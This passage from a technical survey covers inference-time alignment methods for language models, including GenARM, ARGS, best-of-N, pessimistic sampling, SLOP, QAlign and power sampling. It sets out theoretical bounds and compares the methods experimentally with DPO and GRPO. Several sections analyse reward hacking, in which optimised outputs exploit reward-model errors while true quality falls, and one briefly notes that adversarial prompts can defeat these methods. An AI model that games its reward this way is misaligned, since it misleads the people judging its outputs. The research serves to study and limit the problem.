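But the theorem concerns complete responses, and GenARM generates one token at a time. Xu and colleagues take the next-token formula from earlier work on decoding with several language models at once, and it doesn't always reproduce the optimal distribution. In the example, a perfectly trained π_r gives the response through A a probability of 0.24 and the two responses through B a total of 0.76. Since the base model gives A and B equal probability, GenARM with β = 1 chooses them with probabilities 0.24 and 0.76, while the optimal probabilities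 are 0.39 and 0.61. The reward model adds up the probabilities of B's two endings without accounting for how often the base model would write each one, so B's total is too high. If A also led to two equally likely endings, each with a reward of 1, the method would be exact.

### Why a reward model that could be right may still be wrong

Expressiveness means that some setting of π_r represents the right reward. Training has to find that setting from a limited number of comparisons, and many settings fit the same comparisons but assign different rewards to other responses. The form of the model affects which setting training finds, and representing reward as log-probabilities seems to be a disadvantage.

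*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of getting a reward out of a language model. The explicit kind is the ordinary reward model, which adds a layer on top of the language model's internal representation. The implicit kind, used in DPO, is based on a response's log-probability relative to a reference model. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same data with the same loss. When they paraphrased or translated the test responses, the explicit models were usually better at picking the preferred one.

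Their analysis of the training process suggests why. Texts with the same meaning tend to have similar internal representations, so when training raises the explicit reward of one, it raises the reward of the others too. An implicit reward is computed from log-probabilities, which depend on the exact tokens, so raising it for one wording may do nothing for a paraphrase, or even lower the paraphrase's reward. Implicit models therefore rely more on superficial features of the wording.

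Another proposed explanation was that an implicit model must learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that is much easier to check than to solve, which is finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but never produced a correct route. So a small reward model may well be able to judge answers it couldn't write, which is encouraging for using it to guide a larger model.

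The experiments did not include GenARM, whose reward has no reference model in it. But the reference model stays fixed during training and does not affect whether an update raises or lowers the log-probability of a given response, so GenARM probably has the same weakness. The weakness did not appear on mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data, where the implicit models did at least as well as the explicit ones.

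This makes GenARM's token rewards harder to interpret than they seem. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a reward model trained for harmlessness assigns high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel". A model that had learned to distinguish harmful from harmless text would give these scores when the advice is cruel, but so would a model that had learned only to penalize the word "cruel". The second model would also give a low score to a sentence that uses the word to warn against cruelty.

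*UniARM* (2026) extends the autoregressive reward model to several objectives. *LLMdoctor* (2026) takes its token-level signals from variations in how the frozen base model behaves on preference data, instead of training token scores to imitate preferences over whole responses. It then trains a smaller model on these signals to guide the base model.

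## Theory: limits set by the reward model and the base model

Errors in the reward model carry over into the formula for the best distribution, which can only reweight answers that the base model already writes. Theorists have recently worked out how much each limit reduces quality. Much of this loss also occurs with training, so their results also bear on whether leaving the weights unchanged is a protection in itself.

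### Error and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, distinguish two rewards. The true reward r* measures what one actually wants, such as whether a proof is correct. Nobody can compute it while the user waits. The modelled reward r̂ is the reward model's score. For a given prompt, the mean squared error between them is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

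Because the error is averaged over the base model's answers, it can be small even when the reward model is very wrong about answers the base model rarely writes.

The coverage coefficient compares the base model with π*, some better distribution that one would like to match:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the two distributions are identical, C is 1. In the example with three answers, the base model gives the detailed answer 10% of the time, so a policy that always gives it has C = 1/0.1 = 10. A large coefficient means poor coverage, though the name may suggest the opposite.

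Huang and colleagues prove a limit that no method can beat. Write J for average true reward and π̂ for whatever the method produces. For any method, however much computation it uses, and any possible C of at least 16, there is a true reward and a reward model with error ε for which

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With C = 25 and ε = 0.1, the loss is at least 0.125, or an eighth of the scale if rewards run from 0 to 1.

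A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the answers that π* favours make up a fraction 1/C of the base model's output. If the reward model is off by ε√C on all of these answers and exactly right on the rest, its mean squared error is still ε². A method that uses only the scores can't detect this error.

The argument applies whether the reward is used during training or afterwards. Training can avoid the limit only by adding new information, such as human judgments of the answers the model has started to write. The limit describes the worst case, and a particular reward model's errors may do much less damage.

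### Why more samples eventually hurt

Best-of-N falls short of this limit. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on its loss that, ignoring constants and logarithms, is C/N + ε√N when the highest possible reward is 1. The table shows the bound for C = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| Samples (N) | C/N | ε√N | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
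| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The C/N term reflects the risk that none of the draws is good enough, which shrinks as N grows. The ε√N term reflects the risk of picking an answer that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises because of the reward model's errors while true quality stalls or falls.

To see why the risk grows with √N, suppose the reward model overrates one answer in N by ε√N and scores the rest correctly. Its root-mean-square error is still ε. With ε = 0.01 and N = 1,000, one answer in a thousand gets a score about 0.32 too high. A single draw has a 0.1% chance of being an overrated answer, but a thousand draws have a 63% chance of including at least one, and best-of-N returns it if its inflated score is the highest.

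The best total in the table is 0.19, at N = 159, while the ideal rate √(Cε²) is 0.03. The calculation ignores constants, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. Huang and colleagues also prove that the weakness is real and not the result of a loose bound. In some problems the loss grows like ε√N, and in some no choice of N brings it below the order of ε^(2/3). In problems of the second kind, reducing the reward model's error a thousandfold would reduce the loss only a hundredfold.

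Best-of-N has a tighter bound if the ratio π*/π_ref stays below C for every answer, rather than only averaging C. The C/N term then becomes e^(−N/C), and with the same numbers the bound falls to about 0.08 at N = 50. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition if π* is the base model restricted to right answers. Even then, practitioners have to choose N without knowing C or ε for the prompt.

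### Pessimism at inference time

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the KL divergence in the objective with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The best distribution then multiplies each base probability by a weight that rises in a straight line with the score:

$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

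The method works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights of these answers average 1.
3. Go through N answers in turn, accepting each with probability w/M, where M is the weight of an answer with the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted answer, or one more draw from the base model if none passes.

With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the same three answers and β = 0.5, λ is 0 and the weights are 0, 2 and 4. The method never accepts a curt answer, accepts a plain one half the time and always accepts a detailed one. The resulting probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Exponential reweighting with the same β gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, so its result depends much more on the top score being right.

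The bound on the loss, again without constants, is √C·ε + βC + ε²/β. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C·ε, or 0.03 in the example, and requires roughly √C/ε ≈ 316 draws. Further draws do not weaken the guarantee, because β, not N, limits the weights. The training method that inspired this one uses the same penalty and already had the same guarantee, so applying the penalty at inference time brings no statistical advantage. The ideal β also depends on C and ε, which nobody knows in practice.

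Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with four reward models and several base models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unguided base model for two of them, with up to 8,192 samples per problem.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
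| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made both base models worse, and pessimism prevented the damage. With the strongest, best-of-N matched or beat pessimism, even though Huang and colleagues chose the best β for their own method and left N at 8,192. They attribute the small differences between the methods to the right-or-wrong scoring, for which their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal. The choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice of selection rule. For Mistral-7B, changing the reward model turned a 12% loss into a 64% gain.

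Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They argue that average true reward is a doubtful measure when people only ever compare answers. They instead use the win rate, the probability that the chosen answer beats a fresh draw from the base model, and measure the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong answer from a pair. By these standards, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than a new variant they propose. Best-of-N still leads to reward hacking at large N, but the new variant provably does not.

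The two results are compatible because they use different measures. Win rate seems reasonable for chat, where one answer is a bit better than another, but a poor choice for safety, because it counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one.

### Setting the caution prompt by prompt, or from known answers

A fixed level of caution will be too high for some prompts and too low for others. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set it for each prompt from the scores of the candidates. Their method draws N answers and looks at the top √N scores. From the way these approach the maximum, it estimates whether high scores are common or rare for this prompt. The estimate determines a number α between 1 and 2, and the method then picks a candidate at random with weights

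$$w(y) = \left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\,\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

The weighting becomes exponential as α approaches 1 and linear at α = 2. The parameter λ controls how strongly scores affect the weights. With λ = 0.1, an answer with the top score of 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of an answer with score 0 under the exponential rule, 36 times at α = 1.5 (the setting for a typical prompt), and 11 times under the linear rule.

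The method favours high-scoring candidates strongly when high scores are rare and less strongly when many candidates score near the top. Hsu and colleagues derive this from a bound that weighs the gain in modelled reward against the distortion of the base model's distribution. A strong preference is needed to pick out rare high scores, but it adds distortion for little gain when high scores are common.

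Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, on harder mathematics and science questions, and on general instructions where another reward model stood in for human judgment. As N rose to 1,024, the true reward under best-of-N typically rose and then fell. Under InferenceTimePessimism it levelled off early, while under Best-of-Tails it rose higher and did not later fall. They warn that the method's estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples. A more basic concern is that the method uses only scores, so it cannot distinguish a rare excellent answer from a rare scoring error.

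Known answers can make this distinction. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which pushing harder on an imperfect reward model must eventually lower true quality, along with a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding where to stop. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend it to several models at once. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". The base model writes n candidates, and every model in the pool, whether a language model or a reward model, gives each candidate a score s_i. The method then picks a candidate with probability proportional to

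$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \omega_i\, s_i(x,y) \;-\; s_1(x,y)\Big)$$

where s₁ is the base model's own log-probability. Subtracting it once avoids double counting, since the candidates already come from the base model. An algorithm adjusts the weights ω to maximise the true reward on 200 problems with known answers.

Wang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, using an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. The base model alone got 63% right. Following only the reward model works well if it is accurate but very poorly otherwise. With calibrated weights, accuracy fell to roughly the base model's level as the reward model got worse. When the reward model was right less than 40% of the time, its weight turned negative and accuracy rose again, because the answers it favored were usually wrong and now counted against themselves.

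On GSM8K, SLOP with a pool of four small language models raised Gemma-3-1B's accuracy from 43.7% to 62.8%, while the best version of best-of-N reached 59.4%. But the pool included Phi-3.5-mini, which gets 81.5% right on its own, so using the strong model to choose among the weak model's answers was much less accurate than letting the strong model answer. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote the candidates, SLOP reached 84.3% and best-of-N 84.5%.

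SLOP corrects a bad reward model by using 200 correct answers. These are easy to get for school mathematics, but for a quality such as harmlessness they have to come from judges trusted more than the reward model. Weights fitted to those 200 examples also may not suit different kinds of prompts. Wang and colleagues did not test safety or resistance to attacks.

### Reward hacking with and without training

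Experiments from 2022 suggested that reward hacking does not come mainly from changing the weights, so post hoc alignment would not avoid it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more preference judgments than they could afford to buy from people. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models, by best-of-N or PPO, and measured how the gold reward changed.

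It rose and then fell in both cases. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, and β shrinks as the reward model grows. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

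At a given KL divergence, best-of-N gains more than reinforcement learning but also reaches the decline sooner. Gao and colleagues argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure for comparing the methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it for the same amount of optimisation. When they compared the two at equal scores from the small reward model, the gold rewards were similar. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the small model's score and the gold reward, but its gold reward reached a higher peak. On this evidence, selecting outputs doesn't protect against the decline any better than training does, and training can achieve somewhat more before it begins.

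*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality for DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality, although a simple quadratic in d fit about as well.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

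$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Moving further from the base model helps only until K reaches about log M, because the data cannot support more optimisation. Under this formula, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. They tested it with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the human. With noise-free preference labels, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain, though log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The law held for both best-of-N and exponential reweighting. They trained no policies, so the result applies to the ideal that PPO is meant to approximate, not to PPO itself.

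The compute that best-of-N requires is a practical safeguard against over-optimization, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Suppose the gold reward peaks at N = 100. By the formula of Gao and colleagues, the whole gain disappears at twice the distance d, or four times the KL divergence. Reaching that point would take about 5 million samples per answer, too many to happen by accident. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model that the previous one produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a long training run can easily pass the peak.

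This safeguard is specific to best-of-N. In ARGS, increasing the weight on the reward requires no extra computation, so one can make it as large as one likes at every token.

The clearer benefit of frozen weights is that mistakes are easy to undo. An operator who notices reward hacking can lower N, or switch off the reward model and get the base model back immediately. A model that learned to exploit its reward during training will keep doing so until someone retrains or replaces it. But the operator has to detect the hacking by some other means than the reward model's scores, which will be high.

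### Can the right choice be learned at all?

Huang and colleagues assume that a reward model with a known error is given. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, by Steve Hanneke, Hongao Wang and Mingyue Xu, covers the case where only labelled examples are available. Every answer is either acceptable or not, and the true rule that separates the two belongs to a known class of rules. On practically every prompt, the base model gives an acceptable answer with probability at least γ. The learner sees m training prompts, each with k answers from the base model and labels marking the acceptable ones. It then has to pick an acceptable answer from k new answers to a new prompt. A class is learnable if, for any desired reliability, some finite k and m are enough whatever the true rule, the prompts and the base model are.

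Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable if and only if a quantity they call the alignment dimension is finite. Given d pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, there are 2^d ways to label one answer in each pair good and the other bad. If, for every labeling, the class contains a rule that agrees with it, then knowing the labels on some pairs doesn't reveal the labels on the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists.

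If the dimension is infinite, there are always enough unrelated pairs that a finite training set misses most of them, and the learner can only guess. If it is finite, the learner can succeed by running a tournament. It trains a comparator on mixed pairs, which have one good and one bad answer, then compares every two candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If there are B bad candidates and the comparator gets every mixed pair right, each good candidate beats all B bad ones, while a bad candidate can beat at most the other B − 1, so the candidate with the most wins must be good.

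Choosing a good answer can be much easier than learning which answers are good. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers. Answer 0 is always acceptable, and answer 1 is acceptable on some prompts, with no pattern to which ones. No finite amount of data is enough to learn all the prompts where answer 1 is acceptable, but a learner can still choose well by taking answer 0 if it is among the candidates and answer 1 otherwise. The alignment dimension of this problem is zero. A learner that first fits a reward model and then maximises it can fail here, because it may wrongly approve answer 1 on new prompts and pick it.

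Hanneke and colleagues construct another class in which every method that first learns a reward and then optimises it fails if the learned reward is only yes or no. Pessimism succeeds in that class but fails in a third, where the data don't settle which of two answers is safe and a pessimistic method rejects both. Most post hoc methods also fit a reward model first, so they may fail in similar ways. However, their reward models usually give graded scores, and whether these would prevent the failures is an open question.

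The theorem also assumes error-free labels and several labelled answers per prompt, whereas practical datasets usually contain one noisy comparison of two answers for each prompt. Extending the theory to preferences is another open problem.

### What rare good answers cost

The learner can't pick a good answer that isn't there. If a share γ of the base model's answers is acceptable, the probability that all k draws fail is (1 − γ)^k, which is at most e^(−γk). To keep it below ε, which here stands for the allowed failure rate, it is enough to draw

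$$k = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For 99% success, log(1/ε) is about 4.6, so about 93 samples are enough if 5% of answers are good, and about 46,000 if 0.01% are good. This only ensures that a good answer is among the candidates. The full theorem splits the 1% chance of failure between finding no good answer and picking the wrong one, which raises the sample counts to 106 and about 53,000. The amount of training data the theorem requires also grows roughly with the square of k.

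Training has an advantage here. It also has to find good answers before it can reinforce them, but each success makes the next more likely, and the search ends when training does. A post hoc method that selects complete answers has to repeat the search for every request. It therefore suits behaviour that the base model already shows fairly often, such as a politer tone or a correct solution to a moderately difficult problem, and is a poor way to add an ability that the base model barely has.

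### Attackers and long tasks

None of these theorems accounts for an adversary. The quantities C and ε in the bounds of Huang and colleagues are defined for a single prompt, so a low average error on ordinary prompts does not protect against someone who searches for the prompt with the highest error. The learning theorem assumes that new prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, but an attacker has good reason to choose prompts that don't. An attack can also make the base model give acceptable answers less often. If a manipulative prompt lowers the share of safe answers from 50% to 0.01%, the number of samples needed rises from 10 to 46,000.

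Long tasks raise a different problem, because the theorems treat a response as one object that the system can generate many times and then judge. Suppose an AI agent has to take 20 steps, and half of its proposed actions at each step are good, independently of one another. Only about one complete run in a million has 20 good actions, so finding one with 99% probability would take about 4.8 million runs. Selecting at every step takes far fewer samples, since 16 proposals per step, or 320 in all, are enough. But it requires a reward model that can judge unfinished work, which ordinary reward models are not trained to do. Rerunning the whole task is also impossible once the agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

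## Experiments comparing guided generation with fine-tuning

In theory, guided generation and fine-tuning target the same distribution, so a guided frozen model should perform about as well as a fine-tuned one if it approximates that distribution closely enough. Khanov and colleagues made roughly this claim for ARGS in 2024, and later groups have made it for their own methods. How well experiments support the claim depends mostly on who judges the responses and how good the fine-tuned model is.

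### Judging by the guiding reward

Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS, PPO and DPO using OPT-1.3b, a base model they had fine-tuned on Stanford Human Preferences. ARGS guided the base model's generation with a 350-million-parameter reward model. PPO trained a copy of the base model against the same reward model, and DPO trained another copy on preference pairs. The average reward was 5.98 for ARGS, 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO.

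The reward model that guided ARGS also produced these averages. A method that chooses tokens for their reward will tend to get a high reward even if the text is poor. PPO had the same advantage because it had trained on the same scores, so the comparison with PPO shows that searching token by token raised this score about as high as reinforcement learning did. DPO never used the reward model, so its lower score is weak evidence that its answers were worse.

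GPT-4 was a more independent judge, and it rated ARGS at least as good as PPO 72% of the time. That figure includes ties, so the share of outright wins could be a good deal lower. The trained models also seem to have been poor. Khanov and colleagues measured diversity by multiplying together the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that were distinct. ARGS scored 0.322, PPO 0.247 and DPO 0.096. A product of 0.096 suggests that fewer than half of the sequences were distinct, so the DPO model must have repeated itself a great deal and would have been easy to beat.

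### A stronger DPO opponent

Xu and colleagues compared ARGS with DPO again when they tested GenARM. They used the version of LLaMA-7B that Khanov and colleagues had fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. Both the DPO model and GenARM's reward model started from this checkpoint and trained for one epoch on the same preference data. GPT-4 then compared responses to 300 test prompts, with each response limited to 128 tokens.

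The test also included Transfer-Q and CARDS. CARDS, from *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024), generates a short segment, scores it, and generates a replacement if the score is too low.

| Method, against DPO | Won (%) | Tied (%) | Lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24 | 5 | 71 |
| Transfer-Q | 31 | 5 | 64 |
| CARDS | 38 | 8 | 54 |
| GenARM | 48 | 7 | 45 |

ARGS went from beating DPO to losing almost three times as often as it won. The change of judge explains part of the reversal, since GPT-4 had not guided any of the methods. But it can't explain all of it, because GPT-4 had also preferred ARGS to PPO in the earlier paper.

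The choice of baseline probably matters more. Xu and colleagues ran ARGS with its original settings on its original LLaMA checkpoint. Khanov and colleagues had used the same set-up and found that GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding 64% of the time, but they compared ARGS with fine-tuned models only on the smaller OPT model. The two papers are therefore compatible, since ARGS can improve somewhat on an unguided model while a well-executed DPO run improves on that model much more.

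GenARM roughly tied with DPO, winning on about 144 of 300 prompts and losing on about 135. The margin of error on that difference is around 11 percentage points either way, so GenARM could be moderately better or worse than DPO. GenARM beat ARGS 65% to 26%, a gap far larger than the margin of error. Reward models that score tokens directly therefore seem to improve on ordinary reward models applied to unfinished text.

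### A separate scorer

Rashid and colleagues guided PARGS with a reward model trained on partial responses and graded the results with a different one, trained on full responses. This avoided the most obvious source of bias in the grading. The table gives average rewards over 100 test prompts per task. The base models were GPT2-large for summaries of Reddit posts, Llama-2-7b for dialogue and Zephyr-7B for general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset.

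| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |

On summarization, PARGS scored within 0.05 of PPO, well inside the standard errors of about 0.2, and GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summaries 56% of the time. This is the paper's best evidence that the two methods perform equally well, though GPT2-large was already a small and old model at the time.

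In dialogue, by contrast, GPT-4 preferred PARGS to DPO in only 27% of comparisons, with 14% ties, although the difference in their rewards is too small to be meaningful. Best-of-10 earned a much higher reward than either. It may have had an unfair advantage if the same reward model both selected and graded its responses, which Rashid and colleagues don't make clear. However, GPT-4 also preferred best-of-10 to PARGS, by 53% to 36%.

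On UltraFeedback, PARGS easily beat DPO, but DPO scored below the unguided base model, so training had made the model worse by this measure. This comparison is weak evidence about guided generation in general.

PARGS is also sensitive to its settings. In a separate test on summaries, raising the number of candidate tokens from 10 to 15 while keeping the weight on the reward unchanged unexpectedly cut the average reward from 3.88 to 2.21.

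Tasks with reference answers can be graded without a reward model. Rashid and colleagues tested English-to-German translation with Gemma-2b, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Greedy decoding scored 31.7, ARGS 29.4, and a greedy version of PARGS 33.2. The uncertainties are larger than these differences, and the experiment did not include a fine-tuned model for comparison.

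Improvements on one task may also not carry over to another. *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) reports a grammar-correction trial with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The unguided model had an average reward of 3.02, compared with 2.98 for ARGS and 2.96 for PARGS. FaRMA, a successor to PARGS that needs less computation and that the same group introduced in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), reached 3.53. This trial did not include a preference-trained model for comparison either.

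### A small reward model guiding a large base model

Xu and colleagues tested weak-to-strong guidance, in which a small reward model guides a much larger base model. They trained one 7-billion-parameter reward model and used it to guide the supervised versions of Tulu 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The baselines were the DPO versions at the same sizes, which are more credible because the Tulu 2 developers had trained them for their own purposes.

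An automated judge compared responses to 805 prompts with those of the smallest supervised model. GenARM beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion it recovered more than 70% of the gap, where the share recovered is

$$\frac{\text{guided} - \text{base}}{\text{fine-tuned} - \text{base}}$$

For instance, if the base model had a win rate of 60% and the DPO model 80%, guidance would need to reach 74% to recover 70% of the difference.

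The share of the gap that GenARM recovers depends on how it is measured. When Xu and colleagues compared the responses with GPT-4's instead, GenARM recovered about 50% of the gap in raw win rate and about 60% after a statistical correction for length, which is meant to stop judges from favouring longer answers. With that correction, best-of-16 outperformed GenARM and even the 70-billion-parameter DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's short answers, which they think the correction favours when the comparison is with GPT-4's long ones. In direct comparisons, best-of-16 lost to GenARM at every size.

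Even the lower figures are a good result for a method that doesn't train the 70-billion-parameter model, but they still fall short of fine-tuning at the size where avoiding training matters most. ARGS did badly here. At its usual reward weight of 1.5, it produced gibberish, so Xu and colleagues had to lower the weight to 0.4.

### Known answers and equal numbers of samples

These results are mostly of historical interest. GPT2-large, LLaMA-7B and Tulu 2 all date from 2023 or earlier, and developers now put much of their training effort into reasoning. Some newer experiments use questions with known answers, so scoring doesn't depend on a reward model or an AI judge, and give the trained model extra computation as well as the guided one.

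*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) introduced QAlign, which takes a response from the base model, cuts it at a random point and generates a new ending. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the change in reward. After enough rounds, the versions are effectively samples from the optimal distribution that RLHF aims for. The final answer is the most common answer among these samples or, for open-ended tasks, the response most similar to the others.

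The base model was the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B. The comparison model was the released DPO version, which also generated 1,024 responses per question and chose an answer by vote. Other runs used the frozen base model with either best-of-N or voting without a reward model.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Frozen, QAlign | DPO, vote | Frozen, vote | Frozen, best-of-1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
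| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 58.0 | 55.8 | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.8 | 87.9 | 86.3 | 74.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.5 | 45.4 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 62.5 | 62.7 | 59.4 | 57.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.4 | 76.2 | 72.6 | 59.3 |
| Average | 67.1 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 53.5 |

QAlign and DPO seem to have roughly tied in Faria and Smith's experiments, although they conclude that QAlign outperforms DPO. DPO was slightly ahead on three of the five tests, and without TruthfulQA the averages would be 70.9 and 70.7. When they plotted errors against computation, the DPO model did better with small amounts of computation, and QAlign overtook it only with large amounts. This is still a stronger case for parity than any of the earlier ones, because the DPO model was a serious baseline from the Allen Institute for AI,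 where Smith works, and most of the scores depended on correct answers.

The last column is consistent with the theory of reward hacking. With 1,024 samples and a general-purpose reward model, best-of-N did much worse than taking a vote among the same model's answers.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compared a frozen model, sampled without a reward model, with one trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning. Its method, power sampling, raises the base model's probability for each whole response to the fourth power and rescales, which makes likely responses much more likely. Like QAlign, it samples from the resulting distribution by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response. The comparison model was trained on problems from the MATH dataset with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for reasoning. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were as follows.

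| Method (accuracy, %) | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

GRPO scored almost four points higher than power sampling on the kind of problem it was trained on, but power sampling did better at programming. Lowering the temperature, which needs no extra computation, gave about three quarters of power sampling's gain in mathematics. GRPO training also failed for one of the three models. It lowered Phi-3.5-mini's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, while low-temperature sampling alone raised it to 58.5%. The large advantage over GRPO that Karan and Du report for power sampling in that case is therefore mostly due to GRPO's poor result.

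The power sampling experiment suggests that the base model already had good coverage, including most of the ability that people credit to reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that a frozen model can follow a new objective, because power sampling has no reward to replace and only favors outputs to which the model already assigns high probability.

The method needed 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but researchers soon made it faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version that avoids the repeated rewriting and cuts latency more than tenfold. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain. This version ran up to 12.6 times faster and scored 75.8% on MATH500 with the same Qwen model, slightly below the 78.5% that Karan and Du had found for GRPO.

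Later comparisons do not always use newly fine-tuned models. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents another fast version but compares it with the GRPO models that Karan and Du trained. If those models were undertrained, the later comparison has the same weakness.

### GGRO and the missing opponent

Many recent papers on reward guidance do not compare it with fine-tuning. For example, *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) tests Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions, but the baselines it names all work at inference time, such as variants of best-of-N.

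The same is true of Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization, or GGRO, by Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*. GGRO tries to get around the limit that coverage places on methods that only choose among the base model's outputs. It works in five steps:

1. The base model writes until its next-token probabilities are so spread out that it is evidently unsure how to continue.
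2. GGRO calculates from the reward model's gradient which token would be most likely to raise the reward if it stood at the start of the segment just written.
3. The base model rewrites the segment, starting from that token.
4. After up to eight versions, GGRO keeps the one with the highest reward.
5. The base model goes on to the next segment.

Lin and Zhang tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

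| Method | Helpfulness (Gemini 2.5 Pro's score) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 8.03 | 84.0 | 44.1 | 54.0 |
| ARGS | 8.12 | 92.0 | 51.4 | 43.1 |
| CARDS | 8.41 | 91.8 | 50.3 | 35.6 |
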